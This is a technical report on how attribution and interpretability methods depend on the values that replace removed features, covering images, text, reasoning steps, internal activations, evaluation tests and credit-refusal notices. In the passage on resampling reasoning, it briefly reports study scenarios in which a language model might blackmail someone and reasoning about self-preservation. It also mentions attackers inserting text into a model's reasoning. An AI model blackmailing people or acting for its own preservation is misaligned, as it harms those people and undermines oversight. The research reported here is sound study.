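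Sarpong and Commey add that averaging the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, produces a uniform grey square that looks like none of the originals.

The route from baseline to image also affects the attributions. For f = x₁x₂, going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each pixel ½. Changing x₁ first and then x₂ attributes the whole output to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a route that adds large shapes before fine texture. It reports cleaner maps than the straight line gives, but notes that the mathematical argument for this route does not guarantee faithful attributions.

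A baseline can also express a specific comparison. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a model that detects tumours in microscope slides from numerical summaries of small patches. It compares tumour slides with patches from slides without tumours, because an all-zero baseline may have an unintended meaning for the model and a dataset-average baseline tends to favour the more common class.

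A black image remains a common baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses one for every path method it compares, "following standard practice".

### Sobol' indices for image regions

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, brought the two-table calculation from sensitivity analysis to images. The inputs they vary are mask values, one for each region:

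1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw two tables of mask values between 0 and 1, with 32 rows and 121 columns each. A quasi-random sequence spreads the values more evenly than independent draws would.
3. Make the usual column-swapped copies of the first table, one for each region.
4. Turn every row into an image with the *perturbation operator*: mask × original pixel + (1 − mask) × baseline colour. A mask value of 0.3 fades a region 70% of the way to the baseline.
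5. Run the model on all 32 × 123 = 3,936 images.
6. Compute each region's total index and display the indices as a heat map.

This design avoids the problem of dependent inputs, which affects sensitivity analysis on tabular data. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, but the analyst draws the mask values independently, so the indices are valid shares of variance. However, this is the variance of the model's output over artificially faded versions of one image.

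Like Integrated Gradients, the method also can't measure the importance of a region that already matches the baseline. If the baseline is black, fading a black region leaves it black, so the region's index is zero.

Mask values between 0 and 1 give different results from on-or-off masks. Suppose the output is the product of two regions' mask values, so the model needs both regions.

| Mask values | First-order index of each | Total index of each | Variance from interaction |
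|---|---|---|---|
| On or off, equally likely | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 14% |
| Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

With light fading, the two regions seem to act separately. With on-or-off masks, a third of the variance comes from their interaction.

Thirty-two rows is very few for 121 inputs, so the individual indices are rough, but the ranking of the inputs stabilizes sooner than the indices do. In a test with a coarser 7 × 7 grid, the ranking after 1,000 runs had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000. For RISE, an earlier method that averages over random on-or-off masks, the correlation was 0.65.

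A total index has no sign, so it can't show whether a region supports a class or counts against it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes its sign from the effect of hiding each region once. The variant did better at locating objects in most of their tests on images with several kinds of object, but worse on deletion scores for ImageNet, where images usually show only one kind.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) later reported that attribution maps helped users find biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones. This finding covers attribution methods in general, so a better mask distribution may not be enough to make the maps useful.

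Sobol' indices can also describe changes to the whole image. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of a photograph of a weld. Adding up the shares in its table gives total indices of 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. These depend on the chosen limits. Tilt varied by up to 20° either way, rotation by up to 30°, and brightness from black to double the original.

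To study a BMW vision model that checks car emblems, researchers took 100 photographs, varying the lighting and the rotation angle. Every input was therefore a real photograph, though a factory camera might rarely see an upside-down emblem. The interaction between brightness and rotation accounted for 40% of the variance. This analysis can show which conditions a factory should control, but not which part of the emblem the model uses.

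### Missingness bias

The fill used for masked pixels can push a classifier towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this *missingness bias* in their paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet pictures, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", classes that plausibly describe a picture full of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most predictions bore little relation to the part still visible.

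They then ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations from different colours agreed with each other barely more than random explanations did.

One remedy for the bias is to use a *vision transformer*, a network that treats an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Its predictions stayed stable, or at least related to the original image, when patches were removed. Its LIME maps also agreed perfectly across colours, but this is not evidence of their quality, because the method no longer uses a colour. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing also reduced the bias, but an explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

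Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tried a cheaper correction. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a brain-scan model calls half of all complete scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

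A score of 0 means that the class frequencies did not change. Individual predictions may still have changed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Their method, MCal, adds a linear correction to the model's output scores without changing the model itself. It learns the correction from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction on the masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. With two classes, the correction has only six parameters. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture, and that it improved LIME and SHAP explanations of a brain-scan model. Filling in average values gave inconsistent results. For two medical tables, a tree-based model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

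They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial effect in the output. The results support this for a consistent drift towards one class, which a linear correction can undo. But the correction uses only the output scores, so if masking makes a network give the same scores to a scan with a tumour and one without, no correction of those scores can recover the difference.

### Removing a word

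Deleting a word from a sentence is simple, but it can change what the sentence means. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film was not good" a 95% probability of being negative. To measure the contribution of "not", a method could delete it, replace it with a placeholder, or average the classifier's output over words that a language model assigns high probability in that position.

| Removal | Resulting text | Probability negative | Credit for "not" |
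|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The film was good | 5% | 0.90 |
| Placeholder | The film was [blank] good | 40% | 0.55 |
| Likely words | "very" (50%), "not" (30%), "quite" (20%) | 32% | 0.63 |

For the last row, the model gives 3% with "very", 95% with "not" and 10% with "quite", and the average is 32%.

Deletion gives "not" the most credit because it leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. It also shifts every later word one position earlier, which can matter because language models use word positions. A placeholder preserves the positions but may be a string that was rare or absent in the model's training data. Replacing a word with likely alternatives keeps the text natural but gives little credit to predictable words. If "Francisco" is almost certain after "San", the replacement will nearly always be "Francisco" again, so the word's attribution will be close to zero.

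Sridhar and colleagues tested word removal on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using two sets of medical exam questions. They replaced words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS", dropped them, or blocked the model's attention to them. As with images, they treat the resulting shift in the model's answers as a bias to correct. The bias varies with the share of words missing, so they fit a separate correction for each share.

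The number of words removed can matter as much as how they are removed. Fel and colleagues applied their Sobol' method to a BERT classifier of film reviews, removing each word with probability ½. The resulting ranking scored 0.662 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. When they removed only about 5% of the words, the score improved to 0.527. They suggest that removing half of a review often removes the words that support the decision, so that removing or keeping any other word has little effect.

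### Rewriting a step of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know which steps affect the answer. One approach is to edit a step by hand, for instance by inserting an error, and let the model continue. The edited text may be something the model would almost never write, which would make it similar to an off-manifold input.

The alternative is to *resample*, which means cutting the reasoning just before the step, letting the model write a new step, and continuing to an answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) generated 100 continuations for each sentence and compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning.

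The restriction to different meanings matters because a model that rewrites a step often makes the same point in other words. Suppose the answer is correct 90% of the time after the original step. When the model rewrites the step, 80% of the new versions are paraphrases, after which the answer is still correct 90% of the time. The other 20% say something different, and the answer is then correct 40% of the time. Accuracy averaged over all rewrites is 80%, so giving the model another try at the step lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Counting only the rewrites that differ in meaning, the drop is 50 points, which measures the effect of the idea in the step.

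Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences had an outsized influence, typically those in which the model made a plan or went back to reconsider. They called these sentences thought anchors.

A follow-up from the same year, *Thought Branches*, compared resampling directly with hand edits. In decision-making tasks, the edits had smaller and less stable effects than choosing resampled text with the desired content. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, even though a reader might take them for the motive.

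A model can bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. *Thought Branches* therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

Hand edits are still useful for testing how a model responds to words it didn't write, which a developer needs to know if an attacker can insert text into the model's reasoning.

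### Replacing an internal activation

Researchers also remove parts of the model itself. An *activation* is a number, or list of numbers, that one component of a network passes to later ones. Ablating the component means replacing its activation and watching the output. There are four common replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a dataset.
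- **Noise ablation** adds random noise to it.
- **Resample ablation** copies the value it takes on another input.

Suppose a component outputs h = 5 for a prompt about the capital of France and h = 7 for one about the capital of Italy. Later layers compute a score of 48 − 8h, which favours "Paris" when positive and "Rome" when negative. The prompt is about France, so the score is 8.

| Replacement | h | Score | Change |
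|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 48 | +40 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 6 | 0 | −8 |
| Value from the Italian prompt | 7 | −8 | −16 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 5 on average | 8 on average | 0 on average |

The activation h is never near 0 on these prompts, and the later layers depend on its usual level, so zero ablation may be misleading when it seems to show that the component works strongly against "Paris". Mean ablation shows what happens if the component's output no longer differs between France and Italy. Copying in the value from the Italian prompt shows whether the component can carry the information that changes the answer. Adding noise doesn't change the average score, but the score falls below zero in 16% of runs, so a researcher who counts correct answers would see an effect that the average hides.

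Activation patching copies activations between a model's run on a normal prompt and its run on a corrupted one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared two ways to corrupt the prompt: adding noise to the numerical representation of its words, and swapping in similar words, such as another name. The two methods could point to different parts of the same model. Zhang and Nanda generally recommended swapping words, because noise can take the model outside its normal range.

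Mean ablation can also leave that range. Suppose h is −1 for half of all prompts and 1 for the other half, and later layers use only h². The component then gives them no information, because h² is always 1. But the mean of h is 0, so mean ablation changes h² from 1 to 0 and may alter every output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson instead use the constant that reduces the model's performance least on average. Here that constant would be 1 or −1, and the component would correctly appear unimportant.

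Even optimal ablation uses one constant for every prompt, and that constant can be unusual for a particular prompt. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations away from the values a model normally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive.

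In the capital-city example, a later unit might compute max(0, 3 − h). It outputs 0 on both prompts, because h is 5 or 7. Zero ablation sets h to 0, so the unit outputs 3, and any effect on the answer would then come from a unit that is inactive on both prompts. This unit is the internal counterpart of the term δx₂, which appears only outside the data.

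## Checking explanations by removal tests and repeated runs

Researchers have to check explanations indirectly, because nobody knows in advance which inputs a large neural network relies on. They remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, or they compute the explanation again and see whether it stays the same. A removal test needs its own values to replace the removed features, and repeated runs show how much an explanation depends on which values were randomly sampled.

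### Deletion and insertion curves

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test meant to compare heatmaps objectively, since people had mostly judged them by eye. The test overwrites an image region by region, starting with the region the heatmap ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the score of the predicted class should fall quickly. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average fall in that score over all the steps, so a higher value indicates a better heatmap.

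*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two scores that most papers now report. The *deletion* score is the area under the falling curve, so lower is better. The *insertion* score starts from a blank or blurred canvas, adds the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. All of these scores are meant to measure *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness from how much an explanation helps a user.

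The four-feature model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ outputs 18 for the input (6, 5, 4, 3). Explanation A uses a baseline of zeros, so its attributions are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Explanation B uses the population averages (6, 4, 2 and 0) as its baseline, so its attributions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each explanation is exactly right for its own baseline, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

If the test replaces features with zeros in A's order, the outputs are 18, 12, 7, 3 and 0. Their average, a stand-in for the area under the curve, is 8, so the AOPC is 18 − 8 = 10. Inserting the features in the same order gives 0, 6, 11, 15 and 18, with an average of 10.

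| Fill used by the test | Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Zeros | B | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Averages | A | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Averages | B | 14 | 4 | 16 |

A wins on every score when the test fills with zeros and loses on every score when it fills with averages.

### Why the fill decides the winner

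The reversal would happen with other numbers too. In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by exactly the attribution of xᵢ against the baseline b, which is why the marginal ranking did so well in the loan-default experiment of Chen and colleagues. The curve falls fastest when the largest drops come first, so a test that replaces removed features with b gives its best score to an explanation computed with b. The test is circular because designing it requires the same choice as designing the explanation method, namely what to substitute for a missing feature.

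*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) analyses removal tests on linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, the best methods are occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the coefficient multiplied by the input. If the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes on average by half the size of the feature's coefficient, whatever the feature's value. The best methods are then those that rank features by coefficient alone.

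Picard and colleagues also scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 11 different fills. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but they give a reason not to trust it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, so a method can do well just by returning the image to something the network recognises.

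Petsiuk and colleagues explained their choice of fills. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred regions from the surroundings. For insertion they used a blurred canvas because an oval patch on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. Their method, RISE, dims pixels towards zero, so a constant fill probably suited it.

The same problem arises with text. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the Value Zeroing method should in theory set the upper bound on these tests because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. But the paper measures how often the predicted class flips, not how far its probability moves, which may weaken that advantage.

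A removal test can also make a method look worse than it is if the test and the method replace features differently. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* fills removed features with standard normal noise and finds that SHAP's average insertion score is lower than a random ranking's. SHAP normally compares an input with background data, so the different fill may partly explain the low score.

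Unusual inputs add to the difficulty. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking pixels at random lowered the class score quite fast at first, even compared with masking guided by explanations. According to Picard and colleagues' summary, Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal argued in 2021 that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect, and that this affects the evaluation scores as well as the explanations. Their argument fits Hooker and Mentch's finding that the predictions of their 100 networks differed most where there were no data.

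### Retraining after removal

If the trouble is that the network has never seen images with holes in them, one answer is to train it on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. (This is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker wrote the paper with Mentch.) The procedure is:

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
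2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall means a better explanation.
5. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other shares.

Retraining helps separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar pictures. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of complete ImageNet pictures correctly. After random removal of 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike its training data rather than from the loss of information.

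Under ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, clearly beat it.

But the retrained network is a different model from the one the explanations describe. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and determine the label, x₃ and x₄ are noise, and the model uses only x₁. An explanation that gives x₁ all the credit is correct about this model. If the test removes only x₁, the retrained model uses x₂ instead and accuracy doesn't fall. If the test removes the top two features, an explanation that splits the credit between x₁ and x₂, as conditional replacement does, gets a perfect score because only noise is left. The correct explanation ties the other three features at zero, so the second feature removed will usually be noise, and the retrained model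 can still use x₂.

Hooker and colleagues knew about the redundancy problem and recommended testing several removal levels, so that a sudden drop would reveal it. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more broadly that ROAR results provide more information about whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than about one particular model. This information is useful to someone choosing which measurements to collect, but much less useful to an auditor. Another weakness, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

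*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that an explanation can score better on RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) after losing information about the model. In the proof, a label equals the first of two independent coin flips, and an explanation points to whichever flip the model uses. A rule that always points to the first flip contains no information about the model, but it scores higher on ROAR because removing the first flip always removes the information needed to predict the label.

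They then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such artefacts, though some of the improvements were small. The likely reason is the shape of the removed regions. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area, which can hide a whole bird, left it with 28%. Neither mask contained any information about the model.

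### Attempts at a fairer test

Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information without producing images unlike those the network was trained on. No existing fill did both. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the test removes the snow, an inpainter can paint it back in. The researchers instead optimised an image until the activations in the network's last internal layer were close to zero, which was meant to make the image effectively empty for that network. This fill gave a better trade-off between the two goals, but each network needs its own, and explanations that used another baseline are still at a disadvantage.

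Combining scores doesn't remove the dependence on the fill either. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. In the four-feature example, this gives A a score of 2 and B a score of −2 when the fill is zero, and the reverse when it is the average. The paper sensibly reports results for two kinds of perturbation. Stefan Blücher and colleagues had earlier proposed a combined score, SRG, to make rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues found that it didn't fully achieve this when they added more methods and fills.

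Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain ROAR's bleak result differently. Part of an object can have a negative attribution because it is stronger evidence for some other class. ROAR removes the highest attributions first, so those parts stay in the image and the retrained network learns to use them. They propose keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest, and scoring a method higher when accuracy stays high. To save time, they retrain only the final layer on a tenth of the training images, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

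On three small image datasets with 90% of each image removed, all three gradient methods did worse than random under ROAR. Under the keep-the-best tests, Integrated Gradients consistently came first. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because theory predicted it, but part of their theoretical argument is that Integrated Gradients and the test use the same baseline. They argue that the baseline must be shared because an explanation only makes sense relative to its baseline. That seems right for checking whether an explanation accurately describes its own comparison, but it isn't a fair way to rank methods that use different baselines.

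Their larger experiment is more reassuring, because a shared baseline did not guarantee a better score. They measured the gap in accuracy between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, scored 20.7 on ResNet-50 and 15.6 on SwinT.

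Two tests can disagree even when they use the same fill. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for three common criteria, including *sufficiency* (how little the score falls when only the selected words remain) and *comprehensiveness* (how far it falls when they are removed). Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb, really brilliant" a score of 1, which drops to 0.5 without "really" and to 0 without both adjectives. An explanation that selects the two adjectives then does well on comprehensiveness, because the score falls to 0 without them, but less well on sufficiency, because the score falls to 0.5 when only they remain.

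| Word selected | Fall if only it remains | Fall if only it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Superb | 0.5 | 0 |
| Really | 1 | 0.5 |

"Superb" is the better explanation when judged by sufficiency, but "really" is better when judged by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues divide each test into three parts: a distribution of comparisons, a rule for judging each comparison and a rule for combining the judgements. They argue that an evaluator has to justify all three for the particular setting. A removal score is therefore hard to interpret if the fill isn't reported, and a ranking that changes with the fill can't establish which method is best.

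### One applicant, five explanations

Checking an explanation by repeating it doesn't require a fill chosen by someone else. The tester keeps the model, input and method the same, draws new background data, and compares the resulting explanations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They use *explanation multiplicity* to mean substantively different explanations of one case from repeated runs of the same procedure.

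The study used four datasets, five kinds of model and 100 background examples, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. One random seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of background examples. The study changed one seed at a time over five runs to compare disagreement caused by retraining with disagreement caused by the explainer. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each case.

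Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, and less on the two large ones. The table shows the disagreement caused by KernelSHAP with randomly chosen background examples. The model is FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest top-three disagreement on each dataset. A dash marks a figure that the paper doesn't give.

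| Dataset | Rows | Features | Cases where the top feature changed in five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 11% | 6% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | – | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 68% | 43% | 49% |

A change in the top three may only mean that the third and fourth features swapped places. Such a swap can't explain the last row, where the top feature differed between two runs 43% of the time.

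KernelSHAP also samples subsets of features, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that source of randomness, so they do not attribute all the variation between runs to the background data. But three of the four datasets had ten features or fewer, and the method had enough model runs to cover every subset, so the background draw is the most likely cause there.

Explanations of the same prediction can differ greatly between runs. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the rank of existing credits varied from 2nd to 11th. This applicant was an extreme case; for the median applicant,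 three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less consistent than those of uncertain ones. Explanations still varied between runs with conditional replacement. On the Diabetes dataset, two runs of a conditional estimator agreed on the top three features 84% of the time, compared with 77% for marginal replacement.

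### Why the distances looked small

Researchers often measure stability by the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Hwang and colleagues found almost no instability by this measure. They set a threshold by calculating how far apart two lists would typically be if a fixed total of 0.4 were divided among the features partly at random. With 100 background examples, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

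To see how that can happen, take a model with ten features, where two runs differ only on these four:

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| b | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| c | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| d | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The order has completely reversed, but the distance is only 0.009, below the formula's lowest threshold for ten features, which is about 0.12. The distance is small because the numbers moved only slightly, but that was enough to change their rank, since the gaps between them are just 0.002.

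Distance is a reasonable measure for someone who reads all four numbers. They would learn from either run that these features matter about equally, and the distance reflects that. But a rejected applicant usually gets a short list of reasons, and a change of 0.006 can replace the first reason on that list.

### Larger and clustered backgrounds

Using more background data reduces disagreement between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, disagreement over the top three features fell from 49% of pairs with 100 background examples to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it disappeared when every run used all 313 training records, because there was nothing left to sample. On German Credit, disagreement remained at about 9–13% for the two neural networks even with the full training set, because KernelSHAP was still sampling subsets of features. Larger background sets also require much more computation, and explaining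 9,000 cases from Give Me Some Credit already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor with 100 background examples.

Choosing examples more carefully had mixed results. A method called CTE picks 100 records that closely represent the whole dataset. It lowered disagreement over the top feature from 43% to 32% on Give Me Some Credit, but raised it slightly on German Credit and Diabetes.

SHAP users can also summarise the data with K-means clustering, which groups similar records and represents each group by its centre. Repeated runs then gave matching explanations much more often, but these could differ from the explanation computed from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons for clustered backgrounds, 6% for random ones and 16% for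 CTE. The neural-network figures are harder to interpret because some of the models' outputs had changed between runs, but this did not affect the trees.

In the model from the start of this report, f = x₁ − x₂² with x₂ = 4, the contribution of x₂ is −3 when x₂ is uniform on [2, 5]. Replacing that range with three equal clusters centred on 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 lowers the average of x₂² from 13 to 12.92, which makes the contribution −3.08. Using a single cluster is the same as using the mean as the baseline, which gave −3.75. With either clustering, every run gives the same number, which differs from −3. The error arises because clustering removes the variation within each group, and so replaces the original distribution with a narrower one. With three clusters the error is small because the curve is smooth and the clusters are fine. A decision tree's output can jump within a cluster, which may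 be why the trees did so badly.

### Telling sampling error from dependence on the distribution

Hwang and colleagues drew different samples of background data using the same selection method. Paleari and Confalonieri varied the distribution itself in their rice model. Merrick and Taly put confidence intervals around attributions and compared two reference groups. The procedure below combines these methods, but none of the papers sets it out in this form.

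1. **State the claim.** For example, "income mattered more than age for this applicant".
2. **List the defensible distributions** before looking at any results. Treat a clustered background as a separate distribution.
3. **Repeat within each one.** Keep the model and the input fixed, draw fresh background data for every run, and record how often the ranking in the claim changes.
4. **Increase the sample** until the ranking rarely changes within a distribution, or until the confidence interval for the gap between the two features excludes zero.
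5. **Compare across distributions.** Rankings that still differ at this stage reflect the distribution.

The opening model can serve as a test. Let x₁ = 16 as before, drawn uniformly from [12, 16], so its contribution is 16 − 14 = 2. Let x₂ = 4, and consider three candidate ranges for it. The last two columns give the chance that two independent runs disagree about which feature has the larger absolute attribution.

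| Range of x₂ | Exact attributions of x₁ and x₂ | Larger attribution | Disagreement, 100 draws | Disagreement, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 5] | 2 and −3 | x₂ | 10% | 0% |
| [2, 6] | 2 and 1.33 | x₁ | 36% | 0% |
| [2, 8] | 2 and 12 | x₂ | 0% | 0% |

If an analyst runs the method once on [2, 5] and once on [2, 6] with 100 draws each and gets different answers, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the range or from random sampling. With 10,000 draws, repeated runs on the same range agree, and x₁ still ranks first on [2, 6] but not on [2, 5].

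Agreement across five runs is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems. If each run has a 10% chance of reversing the ranking, all five will still show the correct order 59% of the time. Ruling out a 10% chance of reversal with 95% confidence would take 29 runs that agree. One large run with an interval for the gap usually gives the same assurance with less computation. For a slow model, Hart and Gremaud's reweighting test can reuse old runs to explore nearby distributions.

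Results should include the size of the gaps between attributions as well as the ranking. Two features with attributions of 0.050 and 0.049 may swap places under every new distribution without any meaningful change, in which case they should be reported as tied. If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished model, the analyst also has to retrain with different seeds, because on small datasets retraining was often the larger source of disagreement.

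## Choosing the distribution for an audit of a deployed model

Drawing more samples can show whether a ranking holds for one distribution, but an auditor still has to decide which distribution to draw from. That depends on what the auditor wants to find out. With a lender's model, the question might be any of these:

| Audit question | Inputs to run | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse this person? | The person's record, with replacement values from a comparison group | Each feature's contribution to the gap between person and group |
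| Does the model use a protected attribute, such as sex? | Pairs of records that differ only in that attribute, including unrealistic ones | Whether the output ever changes |
| What drives decisions among today's applicants? | Recent applications, with correlations intact | Each feature's share of the variance in scores |
| What would happen if the applicants changed? | Records drawn or reweighted to match the expected change | The same shares, and the approval rate |

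A small credit model is enough to try all four:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt

Income and debt are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. One applicant has an average income and a debt one standard deviation above average, written (0, 1). Their score is −2, so the lender refuses them.

### One refusal, three comparison groups

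With marginal replacement, each contribution is again the coefficient times the applicant's distance from the group's average. Approved applicants have an average income of 1 and an average debt of 0.5, because in this example people with higher incomes also tend to borrow more. Relative to these averages, the applicant's income contributes 3 × (0 − 1) = −3 and their debt contributes −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.

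| Comparison group | Average income and debt | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | 1, 0.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Applicants who scored exactly 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Debt is the only reason for the refusal in the comparison with all applicants, while income is the main reason in the comparison with approved ones. Among people who only just passed, the two reasons tie. (These averages are roughly what we would get if income and debt followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.875.)

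The comparison with all applicants could mislead someone who acts on it. If our applicant cut their debt to the average, their score would rise from −2 to 0, the average applicant's score, and the lender would refuse them again. Approved applicants score 2 on average, so that group includes many people who passed easily. For someone who wants to know what kept them from getting a loan, I think the people who barely passed are the fairest comparison.

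Conditional replacement would change the answer even if the comparison group stayed the same. Against all applicants, it gives −1.31 for income and −0.69 for debt. In this population, people with this much debt usually have high incomes, so an average income counts against the applicant.

### What a refusal notice has to contain

American lenders face this choice of distribution whenever they refuse an application, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A notice can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it hurt the applicant.

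The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either.

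US rules name reference populations, but the lender can choose between them. In the credit example, a notice based on all applicants would list only debt, while one based on people just above the passing score would list both income and debt, with income slightly ahead. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same person different reasons, and both could comply. The commentary does not mention approved applicants as a whole, so a lender who used that group would have to show that the results were similar enough to those from one of the named groups.

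The comparison assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard that adds up points. When features interact, a lender first has to split the score among them, and the commentary doesn't specify a value function for this. It does require the reasons to relate only to factors the system scored. This is a problem for conditional replacement, which can attribute part of the score to a feature the model ignores.

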